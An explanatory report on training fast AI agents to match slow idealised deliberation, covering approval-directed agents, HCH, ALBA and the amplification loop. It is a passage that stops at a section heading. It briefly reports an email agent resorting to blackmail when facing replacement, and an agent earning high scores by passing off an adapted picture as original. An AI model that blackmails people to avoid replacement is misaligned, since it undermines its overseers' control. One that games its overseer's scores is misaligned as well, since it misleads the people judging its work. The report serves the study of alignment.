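# Training fast agents to decide as a slow, idealised deliberation would

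## What is the idea, and why would anyone want it?

Some proposals for making AI systems safe define the right decision as what a very long and careful deliberation would decide. Developers would then train a model to give that decision in seconds. The best-known version is iterated amplification, which the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano developed in the 2010s. In this report, the *reference process* is the slow deliberation, whose answers count as correct, and the *fast agent* is the trained model. If the fast agent can replace the reference process, its users get carefully considered decisions without waiting for the deliberation.

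### One decision, made three ways

At ten to five, a personal assistant finds an email from a client who wants to move the weekly review to Thursday at nine and would like an answer before the office closes. The assistant sees nothing on the calendar at that time and accepts, a quick guess that takes a few seconds.

With a week to work on this one email, the same assistant could reread the year's correspondence and notice that the client's questions nearly always go to an engineer seven time zones to the west, who would be asleep. It could work out what the client will need from that engineer before the contract comes up for renewal, draft several replies and consider how the client would take each one. It would then offer four in the afternoon. But a week is too long to work on a meeting time, and the client would not wait that long for a reply.

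The remaining option is a model that takes the same email, calendar and correspondence and outputs "offer four o'clock" in a second or two, without the week of thought. It has been trained on many earlier emails, each paired with the reply that long thought produced, and has learned what such thought tends to conclude.

People also learn fast pattern recognition that approximates the outcome of slower, deliberate reasoning, a process that *Causality in the human niche* (2025) calls "amortization". An assistant with twenty years in the job sees the time-zone problem at a glance because they have worked through many like it. But people mostly build such shortcuts from reasoning they have done, while the AI proposals aim to approximate deliberations that nobody has ever carried out in full, which causes much of the difficulty.

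### The vocabulary

A *policy* is a mapping from inputs to outputs, in the example from emails to replies. A *learned* policy is one that a training program finds by adjusting a model against examples, so no programmer has to write the rule. Training needs a signal, which OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) describes as a way to evaluate how well the system is doing. One kind of signal is a *label*, the answer that trainers attach to an input and that the model learns to produce. When the labels record what a person did or would do, the model learns by *imitation*. Another kind is a *reward*, a score for something the model has tried, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. The *overseer* is the human, or the human with AI help, who supplies the labels or scores.

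An overseer must know a good answer to write a good label, but only needs to recognise one to give a sound reward. For some tasks, people can do neither. OpenAI's examples are designing a complicated transit system and managing every detail of the security of a large computer network.

*Amplification* makes a slower, more capable system by letting a human or a program call the fast agent many times. *Distillation* trains a fast model to reproduce the output of a slower system. *Capability amplification* (paulfchristiano, 2019) gives an example. A question-answering system cannot answer whether table salt or table sugar is more soluble in water, but a person can work it out by asking the system three smaller questions: how to quantify solubility, how much salt dissolves in a litre of water (360 grams), and how much sugar does (2 kilograms). The person concludes that sugar is about six times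 more soluble. Distillation would train the system to answer "sugar" at once. Christiano's working figures are one second for the fast system and up to a day for the amplified one, so distillation would have to make the work up to 86,400 times faster.

### Approval-directed agents

Christiano came to these methods from an idea he published in a December 2014 essay. The fullest copy of that essay, Arbital's *Approval directed agents*, describes a human overseer, Hugh, and an artificial agent, Arthur. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each available action if Hugh considered it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. In the easiest implementation, Arthur contains a system that can answer questions in English, and uses it to predict what number between 0 and 1 Hugh would give each action after a few hours' thought. Arbital's later *Abstract approval-direction*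 restates the rule as choosing the action *a* that maximises V(*a*), the extent to which the operator would consider *a* a good action "upon reflection".

Most of the idea's appeal comes from the fact that Hugh does not actually rate anything. A hypothetical Hugh can oversee many agents at once. He can think about each decision for longer than would ever be worthwhile in practice, with powerful computers, assistants and the benefit of hindsight, even when the decision is as small as which line of a chess game to explore next.

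Arthur takes only actions that look good to both him and Hugh, so the weaker of the two also limits the quality of the decisions. In chess, Arthur would play the moves Hugh thinks are good, even when better ones exist. Designers therefore have a reason to give the imagined Hugh more time and resources, and amplification is one way to do that.

On Arbital, Christiano also compares this design with imitation learners, which take the action that the user would tell them to take. If Arthur knew exactly what Hugh would say, both designs would choose the same action. Usually Arthur has to guess, and then the size of the ratings matters. In Christiano's example, Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and believes that Hugh knows for certain whether it will hold. If Hugh rates the best action 1 and every other action 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and staying put has 0.01,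 so Arthur drives onto the bridge.

Christiano's remedy is for Hugh to penalise a wrong crossing heavily and needless caution only a little. Suppose Hugh gives 1 for the right choice, 0 for crossing a bridge that falls, and 0.995 for staying off one that would have held. Crossing still has an expected rating of 0.99, but staying put now has 0.99 × 0.995 + 0.01 × 1, or slightly more than 0.995, so Arthur stays. If the ratings an agent predicts show only which action was best, and not how much was at stake, it can be 99% sure what the slow deliberation would conclude and still take a terrible risk.

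A real person probably couldn't do all the rating, as Steven Byrnes (2026) argues in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*. ("IDA" is iterated distillation and amplification, another name for Christiano's method.) He estimates that one human going about an ordinary day considers several plans a second, or millions a year, and that AI labour on a useful scale would probably require billions or trillions of evaluations. The agent therefore needs a learned substitute for Hugh, and Byrnes asks what happens when the substitute's judgment differs from the real Hugh's.

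### Faster, with nothing else changed

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah says of distillation that "its purpose is to improve speed without affecting anything else", but adds that in practice some capability will be lost. Shah expects the loss to be uneven across skills, because what a network becomes good at depends on its architecture, training process and training data. That makes it harder to allow for than a small, even loss. People may be unusually good at social reasoning because evolution selected for it, so a network without a correspondingly large share of social examples could end up worse than people at social problems such as the client's email.

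"Anything else" has to mean the decisions, since the reasoning behind them will change. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, expect that the trained agent generally won't follow the step-by-step structure that produced its training data. It may learn shortcuts that treat a problem as a whole, which they count as an advantage because solving the pieces of an interesting problem separately can be very inefficient. The proposal needs *fidelity*, meaning that the fast agent's decisions should match those of the reference process, which is a separate question from how good those decisions are.

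Developers now use a partial version of the idea on language models. In *SIGMA*, Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues (2026) start with a model and a written document that describes how the model should behave. With the document in view, the model writes sixteen reasoned answers to each of thousands of moral dilemmas and then grades them. The researchers train it on the best answers and the reasoning behind them. In a separate test, where an email agent learns that it faces replacement, the rate of unethical actions such as blackmail fell from 79.1% to 3.8%. The parallel with distillation is only partial, because the trained model still writes out its reasoning before it answers, though it no longer needs the sixteen attempts or the grading. The test also measured whether behaviour improved, not how often the trained model picks the answer that the slower procedure would have picked.

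### Two meanings of "ground truth"

Writers on this subject use "ground truth" in two ways. OpenAI uses it to mean the correct answers. Its 2018 experiments included finding the shortest path between two points in a network, which an ordinary algorithm can solve exactly. The agent that learned by iterated amplification trained without the correct answers, but performed about as well as one trained on them directly.

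Shah has used "ground truth" for whatever data the agent trains on, so he described amplification as a way of generating "better ground truth data". This puzzled a questioner, because such data does not come from the original human. Shah replied that he had meant to stress "better", since an amplified system is more competent than the agent inside it and its answers are therefore better training data. The agent in OpenAI's experiments never saw what OpenAI called the ground truth, but everything it trained on was ground truth in Shah's sense.

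The ideal answer for the assistant is the one it would have reached after a week of thought. The actual training label might be what an overseer wrote in an hour with a few AI helpers. A model can reproduce all its training labels and still disagree with the ideal answer wherever a week of thought would have led to a different answer from the overseer's.

### What speed buys

In the post *Humans Consulting HCH*, paulfchristiano (2018) imagined Hugh answering questions with help from a machine that answers as Hugh would if he were using the same machine. Richard Kennaway questioned the point of this in the comments, objecting that even if the machine runs faster than Hugh, it yields only "the same answer that unaided Hugh would have got, but faster".

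This is a fair account of a single round of distillation, and it is close to what Shah says distillation should achieve. The reply is that people can do more with the time they save. Ajeya Cotra, who wrote a widely read summary of Christiano's scheme, starts with a model that has learned to do a personal assistant's work as the human assistant would, with no new abilities. The model still runs much faster than the human, and many copies can run at once. The human assistant can give one copy the client's recurring meetings, another the lunch order and another the household budget, then combine their quick answers into decisions that an unaided person could not have reached in the same time.

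Christiano's figures illustrate the scale. Suppose distillation worked perfectly, so that the fast agent gave in one second an answer that would otherwise take a day of thought. A person who spent a day asking it questions one after another could collect up to 86,400 answers, equivalent to about 237 years of deliberation. Parallel copies would raise the total further. Hugh might in principle reach the same answer unaided, but it would take longer than his lifetime.

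The figure is an upper limit because it leaves the person no time to read the answers and assumes that the question can be split into pieces that each take a day, which may not be true of many questions. Any distortion that distillation introduces would also affect all 86,400 answers. Even so, Kennaway's objection loses most of its force once the fast answers go into a larger deliberation. It still applies to anyone who hopes that speed will improve a bad judgment, because a faithful copy of Hugh's judgment repeats his mistakes.

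### Three claims to keep apart

The case for such an agent depends on three claims, and any of them could fail while the others hold.

One assumption is that the reference process is good, so that the conclusions of a long deliberation are worth having. Christiano had doubts about this from the start. The 2014 essay warns that very long reflection could change a person's priorities and lead to surprising conclusions, so Christiano was more comfortable with a few hours at a desk under normal conditions. After a week alone with the client's email, the assistant might become suspicious of an innocent request, and an agent that perfectly copied the assistant's thinking would be suspicious too.

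Another claim is that training on labels or scores people can feasibly produce will lead an agent to the reference process's answers, even when nobody has worked those answers out. Byrnes rejects this claim for iterated amplification, expecting none of its algorithms to work very well, but still thinks the approval-directed agent may have some merit.

The last is that the fast agent decides as the slow process would, even on emails unlike any in its training. Shah's admission about lost capability is relevant here. To check, somebody has to run the slow process, or the closest practical approximation, on some of the same emails and compare the answers. Client satisfaction isn't enough, because an agent can please clients with replies that the slow process would have rejected.

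## What is the slow process that defines the right answer?

"A week of thought" is too vague to serve as a standard for the assistant's email. Anyone checking a fast agent against it would need to know who does the thinking, what they may look up, and what happens when one question raises another that deserves its own week. Christiano's early attempt to make the standard precise, *Implementing our considered judgment* on Arbital, starts with the last problem. For example, the length of a flight depends on the weather and the crew's competence, which in turn depends on each member's psychology. Ideally, a person would know the right answer to every related question before answering the original one.

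### Considered judgment

In Christiano's definition, a person receives a question Q and has a few days to answer it. They can write programs, run experiments and talk to friends. They also have an oracle, an imaginary device that immediately returns their own *considered judgment* about any other question Q′. That judgment is what they would have written if they had started with Q′ and spent the same few days on it with the same oracle.

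Because this definition refers to itself, Christiano restates it as an equation. Questions and answers are computer files of at most one gigabyte. J is any function that takes a question file and returns an answer file. R(J) is the function that the person computes with J as the oracle, so R(J)(Q) is the file they write after a few days with Q, calling J as often as they like. J reflects the person's considered judgment when

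J = R(J).

In words, another few days of thought with J's help would not change any of J's answers. Christiano calls this a reflective equilibrium.

In Christiano's description, the same two days repeat with the same person and surroundings, and only the question and the oracle change. The person therefore doesn't remember answering earlier questions, and anything worth keeping has to go into the files. But one step is quite practical, because anyone who has some J, even a poor one, can find R(J)(Q) by spending a few days on Q. Christiano's plan for approximating J with a prediction algorithm relies on people occasionally doing this.

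The equation can settle questions that nobody could work out in a few days, such as whether White wins at chess from the opening position. The person lists White's 20 legal first moves and asks J, for each one, whether White wins from there with Black to play. White wins if any answer is yes. When it is Black's turn, the person asks about each of Black's replies, and White wins only if every answer is yes. At checkmate, the person reads the result off the board. Each sitting involves at most listing moves and combining a few dozen answers. If J is right about every position one move further on, then R(J) is right about the present position, so working back from the checkmates shows that considered judgment plays perfect chess.

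Positions in a chess game can also repeat. Christiano warns that a person who overlooks this might ask about a position that leads back to itself, and J could then give the whole loop any value, even though the right answer is a draw. One fix is to state in each question how many moves remain before the game counts as drawn, so that each question concerns a shorter game than the one before it.

### Why a solution always exists

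If J could only give fixed answers, the equation J = R(J) might have no solution. For example, a contrary person might put a yes-or-no question to J and write down the opposite of its answer. R(J) would then always differ from J, so no fixed answer would satisfy the equation.

Christiano therefore allows J to answer at random. If J says yes with probability *p*, the contrary person writes yes with probability 1 − *p*, and the two agree when *p* is one half. Brouwer's fixed point theorem guarantees that for every person and every set of questions, some randomised J agrees with the person in this way. A randomised J gives each question a probability for every possible answer. The number of possible files is finite, though it has about 2.4 billion digits, so a randomised J is a very long but finite list of probabilities. The set of all such lists is bounded, includes its boundary, and contains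 every weighted average of any two of its members.

R maps each list to another list in the same set. R is continuous because a person and their programs can call J only a limited number of times in a few days, so a tiny change in J's probabilities only slightly changes the chance of each final answer. Brouwer proved that a continuous map from a set of this kind to itself always maps at least one point to itself, so there is at least one J for which J = R(J).

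The theorem gives no way of finding a solution, and there may be many. For example, if the person just copies down whatever J answers, every value of *p* solves the equation.

### Humans consulting HCH

In January 2016 Christiano gave a shorter version of the idea, in which Hugh can consult a machine that answers exactly as Hugh would. Christiano named it *HCH*, a recursive abbreviation for "Humans Consulting HCH". HCH(Q) is Hugh's answer to Q when he can consult HCH. This definition has the same form as J = R(J) but doesn't specify how long Hugh has. Christiano called HCH the best way known so far to specify "a human's enlightened judgment" precisely, though he acknowledged that it had plenty of problems.

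People often picture HCH as an endless tree, with Hugh at the top, copies of him answering his questions, and further copies answering theirs. Kennaway asked how this process could ever finish, since if the real Hugh answers a question by asking the machine, the simulated Hugh must too. Another commenter, Vaniver, replied that it depends on Hugh's strategy. If Hugh answers easy questions himself and splits hard ones, he should eventually get an answer, but if he passes his question on unchanged, the copies will keep passing it on forever without doing any work on it.

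In Vaniver's example, Hugh wants to prove a mathematical conjecture and sees that he could do it with three smaller results, A, B and C. He asks a separate copy of himself to prove each one. The copy working on A decides it needs three even smaller results, and the copy working on the first of those finds a proof and sends it back up. Copies in different branches of the tree may prove the same small result thousands of times, because they don't know about each other's work.

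The original post also defines versions that people could build, which replace the perfect machine with a real system. This could be a prediction algorithm, a reinforcement learner rewarded for high marks from a human who consults it, or a betting market on what the human will say. Each version can be at most as capable as the system it uses. Christiano suspected that the version using the reinforcement learner could probably reach that limit and the other two probably couldn't.

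Even the ideal version is a family of processes. Rafael Harth pointed out in the comments that it has two settings, which human to use and how much time each copy gets. A finite version also needs a limit on the number of questions. Ought, a research organisation that ran experiments on splitting up questions, describes one such version in *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*. Each worker has 15 minutes, and the whole tree has at most *n* calls to a worker. HCH is the limiting case where *n* is unbounded. Each worker receives part of the call budget and decides how much of it a sub-question may use. To multiply 351 by 5,019, for instance, the first worker could ask for 300 × 5,019, 50 × 5,019 and 1 × 5,019, then add the replies to get 1,761,669.

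The time limit is a harder problem than the budget. If the clock keeps running while a worker waits for replies, the entire tree has to fit into the first worker's 15 minutes, which defeats the purpose of delegating. If the clock stops, a real worker can keep thinking without using up any of the time limit. Ought prefers to replace the worker whenever a reply comes back and have a new worker continue from written notes. The imaginary Hugh doesn't have this problem, because the definition can freeze him until his answer arrives.

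### Strong HCH

In the basic version, often called weak HCH, a copy knows only what is written in its question. This rules out some ordinary tasks, such as sorting a list of a million items, because a copy with only 15 minutes can't read the whole list.

A *pointer*, a label that stands for some data, removes this obstacle. A worker can pass it on unread or open it to see the data. A worker can therefore ask one copy to sort the first half of the list and another to sort the second, without reading either half. Ought notes that people who each do one simple step can carry out any computation this way, given enough steps.

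*Strong HCH* gives the copies labels too, so Hugh can return to a copy with a follow-up question or tell one copy how to reach another. In the basic version, a copy answers once and disappears. Ought's scheme also lets Hugh return to an earlier point in a conversation and ask something different, since each reply creates a new label and the old ones still work. A real person can't be returned to an earlier state, so a practical imitation would again need fresh workers and good notes. Most writers who say "HCH" mean the basic version, though Christiano came to use the name for the strong one.

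### How much thinking a tree contains

It is hard to tell from an infinite tree what the process could do, so the commenter cousin_it asked Christiano to name the hardest problem that a small tree could solve. The tree would have ten levels, and each person in it could think for one day and ask ten questions.

If the person at the top counts as the first level, such a tree contains 1 + 10 + 100 + … + 10⁹ = 1,111,111,111 people. If each person works for one day, the total is about 1.1 billion person-days, or 3 million person-years. The answer takes about ten days if everyone on a level works at the same time.

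But ten days is enough only if each person sends all ten questions at once. Often, the answer to one question determines what to ask next. Suppose each person sends their questions in *b* batches and waits for the answers to each batch before writing the next. A tree with *k* levels then takes T(*k*) = 1 + *b* × T(*k* − 1) days, where T(1) = 1. The wait becomes much longer, even though the amount of work stays the same.

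| How each person sends ten questions | Time until the top person answers |
|---|---|
| All at once | 10 days |
| Two batches of five | 1,023 days, or 2.8 years |
| Five batches of two | 2.4 million days, or about 6,700 years |
| One at a time | 1.1 billion days, or about 3 million years |

Christiano guessed that this tree is "in the ballpark" of getting from no calculus to general relativity, at least if its members can use pointers. Christiano added that the answer depended on the human and was hard to know, and that most people were less optimistic. cousin_it was one of them, and objected that a day isn't long enough even to become fluent in calculus. cousin_it also asked what the people at each level would typically do with their day, but the thread contains no reply.

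A good objection is that nobody in the tree can learn calculus over several months and then use it, because every copy starts with what Hugh already knows and stops after a day. A copy halfway up the tree would have to judge arguments in a subject it had first met that morning. Pointers help because they let the tree build up a library that no single member has read, with each member doing a small job on one page. We don't yet know whether the tree could do physics this way.

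### One person with more time

Shah has explained amplification with a much simpler reference process, in which one person just thinks for longer. At step 0, Shah answers a question after thinking for one day. At step *t*, he has 2^*t* days, so every step doubles the time. He suggested that 13 steps, or about 22 years, might be enough for him to answer any question that the person he was talking to could answer in a day, because that person had been alive for roughly that long.

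Thirty steps come to 1.07 billion days of thought, nearly as much as cousin_it's tree. Shah's single thinker would take 2.9 million years, but could remember everything and change direction at any time, and would never have to explain a half-formed idea to a copy. The tree might finish in ten days, but the person at the top would receive only ten messages.

Choosing a house shows when the two should agree. Suppose a buyer is open to 200 cities with 20 neighbourhoods each, and cares about 20 features of a neighbourhood, such as safety and price. Checking one feature of one neighbourhood takes a day, so checking them all takes 80,000 days. Forming an overall view of each neighbourhood takes another 4,000 days, and comparing them in pairs until one is left takes 3,999. One person would need about 241 years. Enough copies of the buyer, working in parallel, could do the checks on the first day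 and form the overall views on the second, then run the comparisons as a 12-round knockout and finish in two weeks.

This works because a copy can judge how safe one neighbourhood is without knowing any of the other 79,999 results. If a problem can't be divided into independent parts like this, the tree and the single thinker could reach different answers, and the designers' choice of reference process would matter. The safety case for HCH requires that a large team of non-expert copies can together do what an expert can do, but it doesn't require the tree's answers to match the single thinker's exactly.

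Extra levels add little elapsed time. Alex Zhu, explaining Christiano's ideas, used a chain of guesses about IQ to estimate that a fairly bright person who knew only arithmetic could prove Fermat's Last Theorem in 2 billion years. A tree with thirteen levels would contain that much labour, but it would take thirteen days if all questions were sent at once. Zhu's figure assumes that intelligence converts into time at a steady rate, but he gives no evidence for this.

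### Circular questions and the virus answer

If the answer to A depends on B, B depends on C, and C depends on A, the equation may have several solutions, and the definition doesn't specify which one to use. cousin_it asked what these solutions might look like, and suggested a "universal answer" that brainwashes whoever reads it into giving the same answer.

Christiano had described the same possibility earlier, in Arbital's text, as a virus V. Suppose V is a piece of writing that causes its reader to answer V to whatever question they are working on, and J answers every question with V. Then R(J) also answers V to everything, so J = R(J) holds, because the equation requires only that further thought leave the answers unchanged. Christiano thought such an extreme case unlikely, since people can answer some questions without help and perhaps no text has this power. In a milder, more plausible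 version, a misleading answer spreads through a network of related questions and distorts the answers to some of them.

One of Christiano's search techniques shows how that could happen. A person asked for the best rocket design searches for a while, then asks J the same question and keeps whichever design is better. Suppose their own search finds the best design with a small probability *e*, and J gives it with probability *p*. The person then ends up with it with probability *p* + (1 − *p*)*e*. J equals R(J) only if this probability equals *p*, so however small *e* is, *p* must be 1, meaning J always gives the best design.

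Christiano calls this approach dangerous. People keep the design that looks better to them, so the search would work miraculously well only if they could always tell which design is better. If some persuasive but disastrous design exists, and a copy has even a tiny chance of finding it, the same arithmetic makes that design the stable answer.

Christiano's first defence is careful checking. Before reading an answer, a person can ask whether there is any reason that reading it would lead to a mistake. They can also split the work into very small steps and repeat every check in different ways. The checks can go wrong too, so this works only if they remove errors faster than they add them. Christiano expected careful people to manage this. If they couldn't, the fallback was to restrict the process to *well-founded* questions, meaning that every chain of questions ends. In a 2018 reply to cousin_it,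 Christiano accepted that HCH has a whole class of solutions without this restriction, and that somebody would have to rule out the bad ones.

There are several ways to make the chains end. Kennaway proposed that Hugh should only ask questions that are "smaller" than his own in some well-ordered sense, as the chess questions are once they include a count of the remaining moves. Fixing the number of levels also makes the chains end. Vaniver suggested attaching the full chain of earlier questions to each new one, so that a copy can notice when it is going in a circle.

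With finite chains, there is only one solution for a given Hugh. The people at the bottom answer without any help, and their answers determine, level by level, what everyone above them reads and writes. A virus that exists only because everyone passes it on therefore cannot arise. Somebody at the bottom could still write something harmful, perhaps while searching through every possible text, and it could travel upwards. Requiring finite chains makes the standard unambiguous, but scrutiny is still needed to catch mistakes.

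### Three ways to read HCH

Arguments about HCH are hard to follow partly because people use it for different purposes. The researcher Adam Shimi distinguishes three interpretations of it: as a philosophical ideal, as an alignment scheme and as a model of computation.

Read as a philosophical ideal, HCH is an attempt to define enlightened judgment. We have no enlightened judgments to compare it with, so Shimi would test it against intuitions, for example that such a judgment should draw on many perspectives and shouldn't change without new information. The condition J = R(J) captures the second intuition well. An argument by Joe Collman shows a case where HCH fits the ideal less well. If Hugh is altruistic enough, he may decide that the client's email is a poor use of so much thought and answer with a treatment for cancer instead. That answer might be better for the world, but it isn't an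 enlightened judgment about Thursday's meeting.

People who treat HCH as an alignment scheme assume it is what they want, and ask how closely they can approximate it and what that would take. Shimi calls HCH an intermediate scheme. It is more concrete than coherent extrapolated volition, which defines what people truly want as what they would want if they had all the facts and enough time to think, but gives no instructions for building anything. HCH at least provides a structure to imitate, and Ought tried to build small pieces of it in its experiments.

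In the third reading, Hugh is a basic operation, such as any algorithm that runs in a reasonable time, and researchers ask which problems a tree of such operations can solve. Evan Hubinger's *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* uses this reading and finds that the answer depends on the format in which the human may write, which is the difference between weak and strong HCH.

How serious an objection is depends on the reading. cousin_it's doubts about calculus would matter a great deal to someone who wants a highly capable system, but less to someone who only wants to define what Hugh would conclude about a meeting time. Multiple solutions damage the philosophical ideal because they leave no single enlightened judgment defined. They worry builders because an approximation of HCH might settle on the wrong solution, a concern cousin_it also raised.

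None of these readings requires anyone to run the whole tree. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded, works on estimating how often a model would behave catastrophically from its internal workings. One ARC researcher, giving a personal view, lists "something to align to" among the things the plan still needs. This would be a mathematically well-defined function that scores how good a model's outputs are, or perhaps states of the world, and it could be "a slow and impractical one". The researcher considers this the most neglected part of ARC's agenda, and favours a more modest standard than a vast tree of copies. The AI would follow the user's current preferences in keeping them safe and helping them learn about the world, and would leave hard questions to the user's future self. It would also have to improve the world as that future self would judge it, without manipulating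 them into approving, which the researcher regards as a real technical problem.

HCH could supply scores as well as answers, since Hugh can ask his copies to rate how good an output is from 0 to 1. Its slowness wouldn't matter. But HCH isn't yet a mathematical function, because every step involves Hugh, a human, and nobody has a formal description of him.

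## How can an agent be trained on answers nobody has time to work out?

Developers can train an agent without a formal description of Hugh if they can sometimes ask the real Hugh questions. He can give the answer he reaches with help from whatever machine they have built so far, but not HCH's answer, which would take a whole tree of people to work out. Christiano's training schemes all rely on labels or scores of this kind.

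### One question in a hundred

Christiano's first construction appears on Arbital, alongside the definition of considered judgment. It assumes a very good prediction program, Predict, which reads a sequence of entries and outputs a likely next one. The developers keep a log of questions, each followed by its answer. J(Q), the machine's quick answer to a new question Q, is the entry Predict outputs when Q is added to the end of the log.

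In 99% of cases, the machine just returns this prediction. In the other 1%, it also starts a training session:

1. The machine generates a practice question.
2. A person spends a few days answering it, calling J as often as they like.
3. The machine adds the practice question and the person's answer to the log.

Each call to J takes a single run of Predict, so the person never has to wait for anyone else. The training label is R(J)(Q), the person's answer with the current J as their helper. The ideal answer is what they would write if J already gave their considered judgment. If Predict makes perfect predictions, the two answers are the same. The log records R(J)(Q) after every practice question, so Predict would then give J(Q) = R(J)(Q), which is the equation that defines considered judgment.

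If each session takes two eight-hour days, holding one for one per cent of questions requires an average of nearly ten minutes of human work per question, which is longer than most emails need. Christiano says that similar tricks can reduce the workload further. With one session per 10,000 questions, the average would fall to about six seconds.

### Practising on the right questions

The scheme fails if the practice questions are random files, which are the simplest choice. Almost all random files are meaningless, so Predict could be right about 99.999% of them and wrong about every question anyone actually asks. Random questions also affect the person. Somebody who flips 100,000 coins and finds that they spell out a sensible question about scientific method has good reason to suspect a trick. What they would do next is hard to predict and essentially impossible to test.

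To fix this, Christiano has Predict learn which questions people ask as well as how they answer them. Each training session now ends with a coin toss. On heads, the machine logs a 0, followed by the practice question and the person's answer. On tails, it logs a 1, followed by one of the questions J has just answered, which may come from the user or the person in the session. The machine gets the next practice question by adding a 1 to the log and having Predict continue it. If Predict is accurate, the practice questions have the same distribution as the questions J has to answer.

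This also gives the machine practice on the small questions deep inside a problem. If the person calls J ten times in every session, J answers eleven questions, one from the user and ten from the person. In the long run, 1/11 of the practice questions are of the kind that users ask, and a share of 1/11 × (10/11)^*d* are *d* steps from a user's question. About half of the practice is within six steps of a user's question.

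Later versions of the method have the same requirement. In their 2018 work on iterated amplification, Christiano and colleagues note that the training questions must cover all the subquestions that arise, and that the designer is responsible for choosing them. One of their test problems takes a fixed way of shuffling 64 items and asks where an item ends up after *k* shuffles, with *k* between 2 and 63. The answer for 50 shuffles depends on answers for 25, which depend on answers for 12, then 6, then 3. If the researchers had picked *k* evenly from the whole range, 52% of the training questions would have involved 32 or more shuffles, and only 3% would have been the two- and three-shuffle questions that all the others depend on. They instead gave equal shares to the ranges 2–3, 4–7, 8–15, 16–31 and 32–63.

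### Predicting HCH, or predicting a person with a helper

It would be simpler to train a model to predict HCH directly, but nobody can tell the model whether its predictions are right. Christiano made this point about an agent that picks whichever output HCH would score highest. He thought such an agent was much more likely to choose good actions than the versions people can build, but that it couldn't be trained conventionally because nobody can provide feedback on HCH's scores.

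The developers train the model to predict the answers of a person who can consult the current model. This feedback is feasible to collect because each label takes one session with one person. The developers rely on repeating the process to bring the labels closer to HCH's answers.

The result can still differ from the best available prediction of HCH, even when the model predicts each answer as well as anyone could. *Predicting HCH using expert advice* gives the example of a model that knows only that Bob's favourite colour is equally likely to be red or blue. If a larger computation asks for the colour twice and checks that the answers match, the real Bob always passes, but the model fails half the time because it draws each answer independently.

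In an HCH-like tree, one predicted Hugh might plan the reply to the client assuming that Hugh cares most about keeping the contract, while another assumes that he cares most about protecting the engineer's sleep. Each guess is reasonable, but the combined reply may be one that no consistent Hugh would send. *Predicting HCH using expert advice* suggests treating the tree as a collaboration between clones with slightly different personalities. Christiano was optimistic that such a team would be useful, but that is a lower standard than fidelity to Hugh. Short tests won't reliably reveal the inconsistency, because a model can get each answer right on average when the answers are taken separately and still get the connections between them wrong.

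### ALBA's two sequences of agents

In 2016 Christiano set out a more explicit procedure in *ALBA: An explicit proposal for aligned AI*. It replaces the single predictor with two sequences of agents. The A agents are fast, and each B agent after the first is a slow system made of many copies of an A agent. The sequences grow like this:

- B₀ is a human.
- B₀ oversees the training of A₁, a fast agent that is less capable than the human.
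- Many copies of A₁, with plenty of time to work together, make up B₁.
- B₁ oversees the training of A₂, copies of A₂ make up B₂, and so on.

The safety argument is a proof by induction, using two lemmas to carry alignment from each step to the next. An agent is *aligned* with the human if, roughly, it tries to do what the human wants. Under the oversight lemma, an aligned overseer that is more capable than the agent in training produces an aligned agent. Under the bootstrapping lemma, copies of an aligned agent can form a slower system that is still aligned and is capable enough to oversee the next agent. The human starting point is aligned by assumption. The oversight lemma then implies that A₁ is aligned, the bootstrapping lemma implies that B₁ is aligned, and the two lemmas alternate for later steps.

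Nobody has proved either lemma for realistic learning systems. To show how the parts fit together, Christiano wrote a short program in which the user at the keyboard plays the human. The program won't work as intended until someone replaces one of its placeholders with a real algorithm that combines imitation with reinforcement learning.

The overseer has to be more capable than the agent, because an agent that understands more than its overseer can get high scores for the wrong reasons. Christiano gives the example of an agent that is supposed to draw an original picture but adapts an existing one instead. The agent needs to look at only one picture to do this, but the overseer would have to consider every existing picture to be sure the result is original. Even a generally smarter overseer may know less about the drawing than the agent that made it.

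Progress also depends on how much capability each training step loses. Christiano expects a fast agent to manage only tasks that its overseer can do and that the learning algorithm can learn. Repeated training without amplification would therefore produce weaker and weaker agents. Suppose amplification makes an agent 1.5 times as capable. If training keeps 80% of that increased capability, the agent ends each round 20% more capable than it started, but if training keeps only 60%, the agent ends 10% less capable. A single percentage is a simplification, since Shah expects the loss to be uneven across skills.

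*ALBA: can you be "aligned" at increased "capacity"?* objects to the induction itself, though it considers the proposal good in practice. Its example is a reward that matches human happiness perfectly in ordinary circumstances and in the few unusual ones that people can think up. A more capable agent might create other circumstances, where nothing guarantees the match. If so, "still aligned, but more capable" may have no clear meaning, and the induction would be preserving a property that nobody has defined.

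I think this is a serious objection to a safety proof, but a weaker one to the aim of fidelity. The answer a person would give with a particular helper is well defined at every level of capability, so each agent has a definite target even where "aligned" is vague.

Recent plans for superintelligent AI contain a similar step, which *Why would AI companies use human level AI to do alignment* calls "alignment bootstrapping". The paper identifies this step as central to the plans of both Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and raises the concern that companies may not spend the resources on it when the time comes.

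### The amplification loop

The later version of Christiano's method fits on one line:

A ← Distill(Amplify(H, A))

H is the human and A is the current fast agent. The arrow means that the newly distilled agent replaces the old one, and then the loop repeats. AlphaGo Zero, a Go program, improved in a similar way by learning to predict the moves its own slow search selected.

In one version of the loop, paulfchristiano starts with an agent that outputs nothing, whatever the input. Amplifying it gives the work of an unaided human, and amplifying that gives the work of a human who can consult unaided humans. Under some simple assumptions, repeating this forever leads to a fixed point very similar to HCH. No computer could run this endless process, but its definition is short because every stage uses only the human and the rule for combining answers.

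Christiano and colleagues don't wait for one round to finish before they start the next. They run four processes at the same time:

1. An expert answers sampled questions by asking the current agent several subquestions, and the system records every subquestion and answer.
2. A second model, H′, learns from these records to do the expert's part of the work.
3. H′ and the agent together answer many more sampled questions.
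4. The agent trains on those answers.

Most of the agent's training labels therefore come from H′, a model of the expert. H′ only has to learn how to split questions and combine the answers, which should take much less data than learning to solve the whole task. But it needs regular retraining because the expert reacts to the agent's answers, which keep changing.

At the start the agent answers at random, so its answers to the expert's subquestions are often nonsense. The expert can still answer some easy questions alone, and the agent learns to copy those answers. The expert can then rely on the agent for easy subquestions when answering slightly harder questions, which the agent learns to answer next. The expert splits a question at most once to produce each training answer, however long the full chain of splits would be.

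A label made early, with a poor helper, may be wrong by later standards. The researchers therefore train on each question-answer pair about ten times and then delete it. Early labels are ideal only for questions the expert could answer alone. Labels for other questions have to improve along with the agent.

### How much thinking each round adds

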